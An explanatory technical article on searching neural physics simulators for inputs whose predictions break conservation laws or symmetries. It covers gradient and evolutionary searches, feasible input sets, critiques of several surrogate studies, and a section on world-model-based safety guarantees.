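# Searching neural simulators for predictions that break physical law

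## Neural simulators and why their mistakes are hard to see

A neural simulator is a neural network trained to predict how a physical system behaves, such as how air flows around a wing, how heat spreads through a plate, or where a cube ends up when a robot arm pushes it. Engineers and scientists use these networks instead of conventional simulation programs because the networks run far faster. But nothing in an ordinary network forces its output to obey physics. A predicted flow can gain mass without a source, or a predicted motion can carry an object through a wall, and the result may still look plausible. Researchers therefore run automated searches for inputs on which a simulator's prediction breaks a conservation law, a symmetry or some other known limit.

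### What a solver does and what a network learns from it

A numerical solver starts from the governing equations, which usually relate how fast a quantity changes at a point to how it varies nearby. It divides space into small cells and time into short steps. At each step it calculates how much of the quantity passes between neighbouring cells, then updates every cell. Smaller cells and shorter steps bring the result closer to the exact solution but take more computing time.

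That time adds up when a task needs many simulations. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimized the wing of a small glider together with its flight path. They estimated that each run would need about ten million calls to an aerodynamic simulation, which takes seconds to minutes per call. At one second each, the calls would take almost four months. They instead used NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on output from the airfoil program XFoil, and it runs about a thousand times faster. A network that replaces a solver in this way is called a surrogate.

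To build a neural simulator, developers run a numerical solver on many inputs and adjust a network's weights until its outputs match the solver's. In the simplest version, the network never receives the equations. It learns to reproduce the solved cases, and its predictions may be unreliable for cases unlike them.

A neural operator maps one whole function to another, such as the temperature everywhere in a plate now to the temperature everywhere an hour later. The review *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (2026) describes the two best-known designs. DeepONet uses one network to encode the input function and another to represent the coordinates at which the user wants the answer. The Fourier neural operator applies its learned weights to the frequency components of a field, so a single layer can link distant points.

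Mesh-based graph simulators suit the irregular meshes that engineers use for real objects. The standard example, MeshGraphNets, encodes the mesh as nodes and edges, passes information between neighbouring nodes, and predicts the physical field at the next time step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it as their main test subject in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*.

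The training of a physics-informed network includes the governing equation. *Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Differential Equations* (2025) gives the usual form of the training error as *L* = *L*<sub>data</sub> + *L*<sub>pde</sub>, where the second term penalizes the residual, the amount by which the predicted field fails to satisfy the equation. But training can check the residual at only finitely many points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives an example in which the training error vanishes but the networks do not approach the true solution, because they fit the checked points and oscillate between them.

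A neural operator can fit its training data well without having learned the underlying equation. Shikhman (2026), in *Forcing and Diagnosing Failure Modes of Fourier Neural Operators*, trained 1,000 networks, 200 for each of five equations, and then tested them under changed conditions. One of these equations, the Black–Scholes equation, gives the price of a financial option from its payoff at expiry. It is linear, so the price for the sum of two payoffs is the sum of their prices, but the networks did not learn this rule. They had trained mostly on smooth payoffs, and their error was on average more than six times larger on a payoff that jumps from 0 to 1.

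### One-shot prediction and rollout

Some simulators predict the final answer directly, such as the lift of a wing at a given angle. Others predict a short step ahead, and the user feeds each output back in as the next input until the prediction reaches the time of interest, a process called a rollout. Each step adds its own error, and later steps start from a state that is already slightly wrong, so small errors can grow.

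In Shikhman's tests on two-dimensional fluid flow, the error at five times the training horizon averaged 3.5 times the one-step error. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic, the error grew by a factor of only 1.6 over twice the horizon. But the networks had damped the chaos, and their long rollouts settled into smoother and weaker oscillations than the true ones. The predictions did not blow up, so a user without a correct solution for comparison would have had little reason to suspect them.

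### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a test input, and a program that lacks a practical one has an oracle problem. Li and colleagues say neural simulators have this problem. The direct way to get the correct output for a new input is to run the slow solver, which the network was meant to avoid. Checking a few predictions this way is feasible, but checking all of them would make the network pointless.

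The solver can also be wrong. *PDEformer-2* (2025), which presents a network that handles many different two-dimensional equations, recomputed 100 test cases with a second solver. The second solver returned an answer every time, but some answers reached magnitudes of around a million. The paper suggests that these equations probably have no valid solution and that the numbers probably came from discretization error and the solver's safeguards.

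Some systems have no trusted solver. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems as cases where people may be unable to write an accurate model by hand and must let a machine learn one.

A tester who doesn't know the correct answer can still check whether a prediction obeys rules that every correct answer obeys. For example, the total mass in a closed box must stay the same, and a mirrored input should give a mirrored output. A simulator with low error can still break these rules. One simulator in the study by Li and colleagues had a median one-step error of about 2% but violated mirror symmetry by a wide margin.

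### Why average error hides rare failures

Developers usually report a simulator's average error on a test set of solved cases that they kept out of training. If the error is 1% on 9,999 test inputs and 100% on one more, the average is 1.01%. More often, the bad input is not in the test set. If failures make up one part in 10,000 of the input distribution, a random test set of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, since (1 − 0.0001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.90.

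*ELADO* (2026), a collection of test data for one class of equations, measures the effect. A Fourier neural operator's error was 1.77 times larger on a test set drawn evenly from easy and hard cases than on one that kept their natural proportions. Retraining on similarly balanced data removed only 30% of the error on hard cases and increased the error on ordinary ones.

The choice between average and worst error also changes how a network compares with a conventional solver. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) matches each network with a conventional solver of equal error. For most of the equations tested, matching the network's worst-case error took a solver that needed much less computation than matching its average error. Shikhman found a similar gap between ordinary and worst-case error for Poisson's equation. The networks had errors under 1% on ordinary test cases, but the worst small, localized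 disturbances of the input raised the error about elevenfold. Similar disturbances left the error on the other four equations almost unchanged. Deliberately chosen disturbances can cause even larger errors, as *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) documents for models of nuclear reactor cooling.

### Planners and optimizers reach the errors first

A simulator's rare bad inputs can turn up without an attacker, because people often build simulators to optimize something. Let *c*(*x*) be the true cost of a plan or design *x*, and let the simulator predict *ĉ*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where *e* is its error. A program that picks the *x* with the lowest *ĉ* favours large negative errors as much as low true costs, and the error matters more as the program tries more candidates. If ten candidates are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a normal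 distribution with mean zero, the chosen candidate's predicted cost is on average 1.5 standard deviations below its true cost. With 9,000 candidates, the gap is about 3.8 standard deviations.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planning with released world models, which are learned simulators that predict what a sequence of actions will lead to. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, centres its next draw on them, and repeats for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the benchmark's simulator. On 148 problems of steering through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tried, the final plan failed on 14%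 to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved; in the other six, it failed on 8% or less. Scores computed from the model's own predictions were little better than chance at separating good plans from bad ones.

Hardware designers encounter the same problem. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of inductors for microchips, calls it the "optimization illusion": a surrogate that does well on held-out data predicts that a design hits its target almost exactly, but the solver shows that it misses. Affinita and colleagues deliberately caused the effect by removing the constraint that kept their glider wing in the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. The predicted landing cost fell by 17%, but the wing section with this predicted cost was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper and lower surfaces crossed. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, so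 even the solver could not establish how wrong the network was.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how the actions a planner chooses lead to states that the training data rarely covered, and how the model's errors in those states accumulate as the planner rolls it forward.

### Safety guarantees that rest on a world model

This weakness matters to a family of AI safety proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", in which systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The guarantee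 therefore applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would give. A trained black-box simulator is Level 1, just above having no world model.

The paper also gives a simple rule for including model error in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *ε* at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37%. The rule requires *ε* to hold in the states the policy visits. An error rate measured on ordinary test data does not guarantee this, because a policy chosen with the model's help tends to move towards states where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is.

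Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter replied that physicists do have complete laws for the everyday world. That may be true, but Dalrymple and colleagues had already granted that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

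Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that the model must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare incoming data with the model while the system runs and switch to a cautious backup when the two diverge. One critic in the comments thought useful sound bounds of this kind were unachievable, and added that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A search for errors is directly relevant to this dispute about feasibility because a single counterexample refutes a claim of soundness. For a bare neural simulator, there is no such claim to refute until someone attaches an error margin to its predictions.

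Later documents keep the same emphasis. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. The British state research agency ARIA funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme because it expected general models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Machine-checked proofs became much easier to produce during 2026, so more now depends on whether the world model itself is true.

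### Falsification and the four parts of a search

A tester can write a physical requirement on a simulator as a statement that the violation *v*(*x*) is at most *τ* for every *x* in a set *X* of allowed inputs. An input with *v*(*x*) > *τ* is a counterexample that refutes the statement, and searching for one is called falsification. A search that finds no counterexample does not by itself prove the requirement holds, since an untested input might violate it. Dalrymple and colleagues build this limit into their scale for verifiers, which places automated searches, including those that follow gradients, at Levels 4 to 7. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the tester can bound how much of the input space remains uncovered.

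Four choices define such a search: the method, the feasible set, the score and the tolerance. The method determines which input to try next. Random sampling is the simplest method but can understate the worst case, as *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) documents for a neural operator in simulated wave hardware. The feasible set *X* contains the inputs that could occur in reality. For a simulator of fluid in a closed box, these have no negative densities and only speeds that the box could contain. If the set is too broad, the search returns impossible inputs, like the wing that crosses itself, which the developer can fairly dismiss.

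The score *v* is, in this case, the relative change in total mass between the input and the prediction. A prediction that puts all the fluid in the wrong corner can still score zero, because it conserves mass perfectly. The tolerance *τ* has to allow for measurement error, since a program that computes a physical quantity on a finite grid usually finds a small violation even in a correct solution. Li and colleagues accept a test only if its tolerance exceeds that violation. With a lower tolerance, both the solver and the network would fail the test.

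## How the search finds bad inputs

A search for bad inputs is a constrained maximization. The tester chooses a score *S*(*x*) that rises as the prediction for input *x* gets worse, then searches the feasible set *X* for the input with the highest score. If the score is the violation *v*, the tester can stop at the first counterexample or continue to see how bad the failures can get. Many searches are local, meaning they start from a realistic input, such as a case from the test set, and allow only limited changes to it.

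Two common methods are projected gradient ascent, which needs access to the network's internals, and differential evolution, which only needs to run the network.

### Projected gradient ascent

Training adjusts a network's weights while the inputs stay fixed. Projected gradient ascent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the simulator on the current input and compute the score.
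2. Use backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients in training, to calculate how the score responds to a small change in each input value.
3. Move the input a small distance in the direction that raises the score fastest.
4. If the new input lies outside the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This step is the projection.

Each step updates the input by *x* ← Π<sub>*X*</sub>(*x* + *α*∇*S*(*x*)), where *α* is the step size and Π<sub>*X*</sub> is the projection. Adesoji and Chen (2022) applied the method to neural operators in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*. They used a common variant that keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every input value moves by exactly *α* per step, and then clips the total change to a limit *ε*. They took ten steps of size *ε*/10 and restarted the search ten times because gradient ascent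 can get stuck at a local maximum.

The projection brings physical knowledge into the search. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) searched simulators of three-dimensional turbulence with 30 gradient steps per starting state. After each step, they projected the perturbation to the starting state onto velocity fields that neither create nor destroy fluid. They then rescaled it to 5% of the size of the state, which is about the network's error when it predicts one step ahead. One of their scores combined two physical violations, the amount of fluid that the prediction created or destroyed and the change in total energy. Another rewarded predictions that did not change over time, and a third rewarded strong amplification of the perturbation. All of these scores can be computed without the solver.

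The team also measured how much one step multiplies a small disturbance. The largest factor they found was 2.86 for a standard network and 1.036 for the true equations, and the disturbances that produced these factors were almost perpendicular. So knowing where real turbulence is unstable would not have led a tester to the network's weak points.

The same scheme works with other scores and constraints. *StablePDENet* (2026) uses the physics loss, computed from the governing equation, as the score. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) searches for starting weather that leads to extreme heat, and replaces the hard limit with a penalty for departing from the original state. A penalty is easier to optimize but does not guarantee that the final input stays within a given distance of the original.

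How far the search can move an input also depends on the rule for changing it. An add rule changes the old value by at most *ε*. A replace rule lets the search set the input to any value in a fixed range, whatever it was before, so the change can be large if the input starts outside that range. For example, if the range is one standard deviation either side of the mean, an input that starts two standard deviations below the mean can move by three standard deviations.

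### Why gradients fail over long rollouts

Backpropagation through a rollout has to pass through every step. The derivative of the final state with respect to the first is a product of matrices, *J<sub>T</sub>* ⋯ *J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>1</sub>, where *J<sub>t</sub>* describes how the output of step *t* responds to its input. If a typical step stretches a small change by 10%, then 100 steps stretch it almost 14,000-fold. If a typical step shrinks the change by 10%, almost nothing of it remains after 100 steps.

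Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced failures in robot simulation, molecular simulation and the training of learned optimizers to this product. The gradient is still mathematically correct, but it gives the slope of a tiny ripple instead of the broad slope. They illustrate this with the function 0.1 sin(*wx*/π) + (*x*/10)<sup>2</sup> + 0.1. Raising *w* makes the ripples steeper but leaves the broad valley unchanged, so the gradient becomes less useful for finding the bottom. Methods that only compare function values at scattered points can then estimate the broad slope better, but they become inefficient with many inputs.

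In chaotic systems, gradients inherently become unreliable over long runs. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, checked gradients from a physics-based atmosphere model against the differences between runs with slightly shifted inputs. The gradients degraded beyond 14 days and failed by about 28 to 30 days. The researchers therefore optimized segments of 8 to 14 days in sequence, without passing gradients between them. This works when the search can alter conditions throughout the run, as theirs could with ocean temperatures, but it does not help a tester who may change only the initial state.

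Both the network and the physics affect how long a neural simulator's gradients stay useful. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) uses the system's chaotic timescale to estimate the rollout length at which gradients explode, but warns that the estimate means little while the network still models the system poorly. A network may damp the chaos, as Shikhman's did, or add instability, as in the turbulence experiments. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022), gradient search through a learned fluid simulator kept producing better designs up to 225 steps, possibly because the developers had added noise during training. To find out how far a particular network's gradients can be trusted, a tester can repeat the check that Dubey's team made.

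Memory also limits the search. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) finds starting conditions that improve a forecast by following gradients back through every six-hour step of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network. Longer forecasts need more memory, so the researchers used a coarser version of the network.

### Differential evolution

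Differential evolution needs no gradients. It combines candidate inputs from a population to make new ones and keeps whichever score higher. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, the study of reactor cooling models, used it to stress-test networks with 102 inputs by changing only 1, 3, 5 or 10 of them.

1. **Encoding.** Each candidate is a list of *k* pairs. One number in a pair selects an input and the other gives its new value. With *k* = 1, the candidate (28.3, 0.6) sets input 28 to 0.6 after rounding. Values are in standard deviations from the training mean and must lie between −1 and 1, so this is a replace rule.
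2. **Starting population.** The program spreads 40 × *k* candidates evenly over the allowed range.
3. **Mutation.** For each candidate, the program builds a challenger. It takes the best candidate so far and adds the difference between two others picked at random, multiplied by a factor *F* between 0.5 and 1: *g*<sub>new</sub> = *g*<sub>best</sub> + *F*(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>). As the population closes in on a good region these differences shrink, and the search takes finer steps.
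4. **Selection.** The program clips the challenger to the allowed range, runs the network on it, and keeps it only if it scores higher than the candidate it would replace.
5. **Budget.** The search stops after 150 generations, or after 30 without improvement. A local optimizer then fine-tunes the values without changing which inputs they belong to.

The search takes at most about 6,000 network runs per test case when *k* = 1 and 60,000 when *k* = 10. On one graphics processor, a search took between 30 seconds and five minutes.

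### Four networks for a heat exchanger

That study models a rectangular channel that heats the fluid flowing through it. Two inputs give the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the other 100 give the heat flowing through the wall at points along the channel. The networks predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The researchers trained four designs, three of them related to DeepONet, on 1,236 solver runs, then searched around each of 310 test cases. On the unchanged test cases, the networks had errors of 1.3% to 1.5%.

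The score for a changed input *x*′ was *E* = ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖, where *f* is the network and *x* is the original input. A search succeeded if *E* exceeded 30%. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the search succeeded, with the result for random changes in brackets.

| Network | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | *d*<sub>eff</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
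| MIMONet | 9.4 (0.3) | 13.1 (0.3) | 22.6 (0.3) | 36.1 (0.6) | 31.9 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 (0.0) | 22.6 (0.0) | 47.7 (0.6) | 62.3 (1.6) | 31.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 (0.3) | 94.5 (1.0) | 100 (3.9) | 100 (8.7) | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 (0.6) | 25.2 (1.9) | 28.4 (3.9) | 29.6 (8.7) | 1.0 |

The random baseline is weak because it had only 50 tries per test case, against thousands for the evolutionary search. For three of the networks, every successful single change was to the inlet speed or temperature, and 50 random picks from 102 inputs miss the inlet speed about 61% of the time. Trying the highest and lowest allowed values of these two inputs would take four runs and might find many of the same cases. The comparison shows that random sampling misses failures, but not that finding them requires a sophisticated search.

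The study also compared evolution with projected gradient ascent. Gradient ascent succeeded on at most 6% of cases for POD-DeepONet, where evolution reached 34%, and on 6% for S-DeepONet with three changes, where evolution reached 94%. On NOMAD with ten changes, gradient ascent did better, succeeding on 82% of cases to evolution's 66%. The evolution rates differ from those in the main results, so this comparison probably used fewer test cases. The researchers attribute gradient ascent's poor results to poor gradients in the networks where it did badly, but the settings may also have contributed. Gradient ascent took 100 steps of size 0.01. If a step moves an input by no more than 0.01, a single run covers at most half of the range from −1 to 1, while evolution could jump anywhere in that range.

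The last column of the table measures how concentrated a network's sensitivity is. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the size of the change in the whole predicted field per unit change in input *i*, for very small changes. The effective perturbation dimension is

*d*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>.

*d*<sub>eff</sub> is 1 if only one input has any effect and 102 if all 102 have equal effect. It matters for searches that change few inputs because, for very small changes, the most sensitive input alone can produce at least 1/√*d*<sub>eff</sub> of ‖*s*‖ = √(Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>), the study's measure of overall sensitivity. This follows because the largest *s<sub>i</sub>* times Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* is at least Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, and dividing both sides by Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* and then by ‖*s*‖ gives the bound. The bound is 0.48 for S-DeepONet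 and 0.18 for MIMONet.

POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity but not the highest success rates. The study attributes this to two things: the network's output is always a combination of 32 fixed patterns per field, which limits how far a prediction can move, and its average sensitivity per input is only about a tenth of that of MIMONet or NOMAD. That average is misleading, though, because 100 of its 102 sensitivities are practically zero. Calculating ‖*s*‖ from the published averages gives POD-DeepONet about three quarters of the overall sensitivity of the other networks. Because the overall sensitivities are this similar, concentration should determine how much effect a single change can have, and the one-input success rates follow *d*<sub>eff</sub> closely. Concentration does not explain why S-DeepONet's success rate jumps to 94.5% with three changes.

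### Separating error from correct change

The score *E* measures how far a network's prediction moved, not its error. The researchers did not run the solver at the changed inputs, and a correct prediction should move too. For example, the search may raise the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second. An incompressible fluid must then flow about 19% faster through the whole channel, because inflow must equal outflow. A network that kept its old prediction would violate conservation of mass.

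The pressure should change even more. By a rough estimate that does not come from the study, the pressure drop along the channel would probably rise by between 19% and 40%. The lower figure assumes that the drop grows in proportion to speed, as friction does in laminar (smooth and orderly) flow, which is how the study describes its flow. The higher figure assumes that the drop grows with the square of the speed. Obstacles in the channel probably put the true figure somewhere in between.

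The published numbers suggest that much of the one-input result is correct change of this kind. Inlet speeds in the data are spread evenly between 4 and 5 metres per second, and raising the speed to its upper limit makes the most difference where the inlet flow is slowest. If the successes for MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet were the slowest test cases, the correct rise in velocity would average about 18% for MIMONet and NOMAD, and 16% for POD-DeepONet. The study reports average changes of 17.3%, 17.3% and 16.0% in the only velocity component large enough to carry the main flow. The match may be a coincidence, and only running the solver could show whether it is.

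The successful searches changed the predicted pressure by 51% to 73% on average, but the researchers probably calculated these percentages on rescaled fields. They had rescaled each output to run from −1 to 1 over the training data, where pressure varied only between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals, a span of 4%. Changes of 51% to 73% in pascals would put the pressure far outside that range. On the rescaled fields, a 30% change in pressure is at most about 590 pascals, or 0.6% of the actual pressure.

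The clean errors of 1.3% to 1.5%, however, come from predictions converted back to physical units. The networks' validation loss implies an error of roughly 11% or more on the rescaled fields. The study's claim that errors grew 25-fold to 42-fold therefore compares two different quantities, probably on different scales. The scale of the combined score is unclear because the velocity figures fit physical units but the pressure figures do not.

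The evidence against S-DeepONet is stronger. When the search changed three inputs, the predicted main velocity component changed by 38% on average in the successful cases, twice the most that an allowed change in inlet speed should cause. In about half of these cases, the search had changed only heat-flux values. Heat drives some of the motion through buoyancy, but different heating at three of 100 points on the wall is unlikely to alter the whole flow that much. Whether such uneven heating could occur in a real exchanger is a separate question.

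A theorem in the same study shows that as a network approaches the true system in both its outputs and its sensitivities, the change that a search can cause in its output approaches the true system's own response. *E* therefore cannot serve as a measure of error, since a perfect network would score badly on it wherever the real system is sensitive, though the researchers conclude instead that accurate networks are inherently vulnerable. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) argues that the network's output should change as the solver's does, and so scores the difference between them at the changed input.

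Adesoji and Chen had already targeted that difference in 2022, but they took a shortcut for two of their three equations. Instead of running the solver on the changed input, they found the most similar input in a collection of 5,000 or 10,000 solved cases and used its solution as the correct answer. They acknowledge that the changed input can be very different from its closest match, so part of the measured error comes from the lookup. In both cases the error grew faster than the size of the change. For the third equation, which describes fluid flow, they ran the solver and found slower growth. They suggest the exact solver as one possible reason. But the paper's conclusion describes the same fluid-flow curve as roughly cubic, so the 2022 results are better read as an early demonstration of the method than as a measurement.

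### Random noise and searched changes

Shikhman compared the networks' predictions with the true solution for the changed input, but added random noise instead of searching for bad changes. The noise amounted to a few percent of the input. He divided the new error by the original one, so a ratio of 1 means that the noise did not change the error. Apart from the elevenfold rise for Poisson's equation, the average ratios were between 0.96 and 1.02.

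These results do not contradict the heat exchanger study, because the two differ in both the score and the way of choosing inputs. They do show that a network can pass a noise test without much being learned about its worst case. Shikhman's networks tended to smooth their inputs, and random noise consists largely of fine detail that smoothing removes. Dai and colleagues measured the gap on a single network. It multiplied small-scale random noise by 1.04 per step and the worst disturbance they found by 2.86. A tester who tried only noise would have thought the network nearly neutral. (Even the response to noise was wrong, since the true flow shrinks such noise to 0.417 of its size in one step.)

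### Training on the inputs that a search finds

Inputs that a search finds can also become training data. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) follows up the heat exchanger work with a study of Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid motion, and this time compares the network with the solver at the changed input. The search adds a smooth bump to the starting velocity, which covers about 20 of 64 grid points and can be 30% to 60% as high as the typical peak. A DeepONet trained in the standard way had an error of 3.27% on ordinary inputs and 12.15% on the inputs that the evolutionary search found.

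Their remedy alternates between searching and training. After each search, the researchers run the solver on new inputs like the ones that caused trouble, add the results to the training data, and retrain. If the error on ordinary inputs rises by more than 10%, the next batch contains more ordinary cases. They also put a small network in front of the DeepONet that compresses the input and so removes fine detail. All versions had the same budget of 600 solver runs:

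| Training | Error on ordinary inputs | Error on inputs from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added to the data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Compression only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Repeated search and retraining | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Both | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Most of the gain is credible, since the reference is the solver and the budget is equal. The last figure is odd because the search could leave an input unchanged by choosing a bump of height zero, so a search that maximized the error would find an error at least as large as the one on the same ordinary inputs. Either it maximized something else, such as the change in the prediction, or the two columns come from different inputs. The 0.83% may therefore understate the worst case.

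Dai and colleagues found a larger benefit in turbulence. They ran the solver once on each state from their searches, and on other states taken from the network's own rollouts or made by disturbing training data. Fine-tuning the network on the results raised the median time before a rollout failed from 21 steps to 721. Fine-tuning on the same amount of new solver data from ordinary flow raised it only to 47.

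## Keeping the search to physically possible inputs

A search with no limits on its inputs mostly returns failures that a developer can dismiss. For example, if it gives a fluid simulator a starting state with negative density, there is no correct prediction to compare the output with.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, first searched FourCastNet, a neural weather model, without limits on the input. The search could change any of 20 weather variables by any amount at about a million grid points, and it pushed a 24-hour temperature forecast towards the conditions expected four days later. They call this version impractical because a meteorologist would easily spot the strange starting data.

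### Ways of drawing the feasible set

The loosest common choice is a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance *ε* of a realistic starting input *x*<sub>0</sub>:

*X* = {*x* : ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ *ε*}.

If a step leaves the ball, the projection shrinks the change until it fits: Π(*x*) = *x*<sub>0</sub> + (*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>) · min(1, *ε*/‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖). The ball limits the total size of the change but barely restricts how it is spread across the inputs. With Euclidean distance, changing 100 inputs by 0.1 each uses as much of *ε* as changing one input by 1. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) splits a weather input into components of different spatial and temporal scale and controls the size of the change in each, so that the result stays close to the original.

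Per-input ranges set a lower and upper limit for each value: *X* = {*x* : *a<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*}. The projection clips each value to its range. This keeps out negative densities and impossible speeds, but it treats the inputs as if they could vary independently.

Many physical laws tie inputs together, and the simplest ties are linear equations, *Ax* = *b*. A fixed total mass is one example. If the equations do not duplicate each other, the nearest point that satisfies them is

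Π(*x*) = *x* − *A*<sup>T</sup>(*AA*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>(*Ax* − *b*).

For an incompressible fluid, the velocity field **u** must satisfy ∇·**u** = 0, meaning that as much fluid leaves each point as enters it. Suppose the search has produced a field **w** that breaks this rule. In a periodic box, the nearest field that obeys it is **u** = **w** − ∇*φ*, where *φ* solves ∇²*φ* = ∇·**w**. Taking the divergence of both sides confirms this, since ∇·**u** = ∇·**w** − ∇²*φ* = 0. A computer can do the calculation separately for each wave in the field's Fourier series. If the wave has direction **k** and velocity amplitude **ŵ**, then

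**û** = **ŵ** − **k**(**k**·**ŵ**)/|**k**|².

For **k** = (3, 4) and **ŵ** = (1, 2), the correction is (1.32, 1.76) and the result is (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to **k**, as the rule requires. Dai and colleagues used a projection of this kind in their turbulence searches and then rescaled the perturbation. Multiplying a divergence-free field by a constant keeps it divergence-free, but clipping individual velocities afterwards would generally make the divergence nonzero again.

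A stricter method builds each input from a few parameters, *x* = *g*(*θ*), and searches over *θ*. Roy and colleagues defined the smooth bumps in their Burgers' equation study this way. At grid point *j*, the search adds

*δ<sub>j</sub>* = *m* exp(−(*j* − *c*)²/(2 · 5²)),

and chooses only the centre *c* and the height *m*, which must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. It therefore picks two numbers instead of 64.

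The last approach uses a probability model of realistic states and allows only inputs whose probability is at least some threshold *c*: *X* = {*x* : *p*(*x*) ≥ *c*}. For molecules, the energy of a configuration gives this probability directly. For weather, researchers have to learn it from past data. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who trains a detector on historical observations to judge how likely each new input is.

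### Possible values in an impossible combination

The heat exchanger study shows how per-input ranges can fail. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* concludes that its changed inputs are physically feasible because every new value lies within a realistic range. But every wall-heating profile in the study has the same shape, half a sine wave along the channel:

*q*(*z*) = *q*<sub>max</sub> sin(π*z*/*H*),

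where *H* is the channel's length and *q*<sub>max</sub> is the peak heat flux. The network receives 100 values, but a single number determines them all. Changing one of them gives a profile that no value of *q*<sub>max</sub> can produce.

The departure is largest at the ends, where the half sine falls to zero. At the last three points the half sine is below 8% of its peak, so a profile that peaks at 20,000 watts per square metre stays below 1,600 there. The search cannot insert a value below 6,285, because the study calculated one range for all 100 points together. The successful attacks on S-DeepONet cluster at these points.

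The study also argues that a standard multivariate check, the squared Mahalanobis distance, would miss the changes. This distance is *D*² = (*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*x* − *μ*), where *μ* is the mean and Σ describes how the inputs vary together. The study assumes that each changed input adds at most 1 to *D*², which would hold if the inputs varied independently. But the 100 heating values rise and fall in exact proportion, so the data have no variance in any direction away from the half-sine shape. Even a small change at one point therefore makes the distance unbounded.

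Inlet speed and temperature vary independently, so this objection doesn't apply to the successful single changes to those two inputs, which were physically possible. But a search that changes three different inputs has to change the heating profile, because there are only two inlet values. S-DeepONet's 94.5% success rate with three changes therefore depends on heating profiles outside the family.

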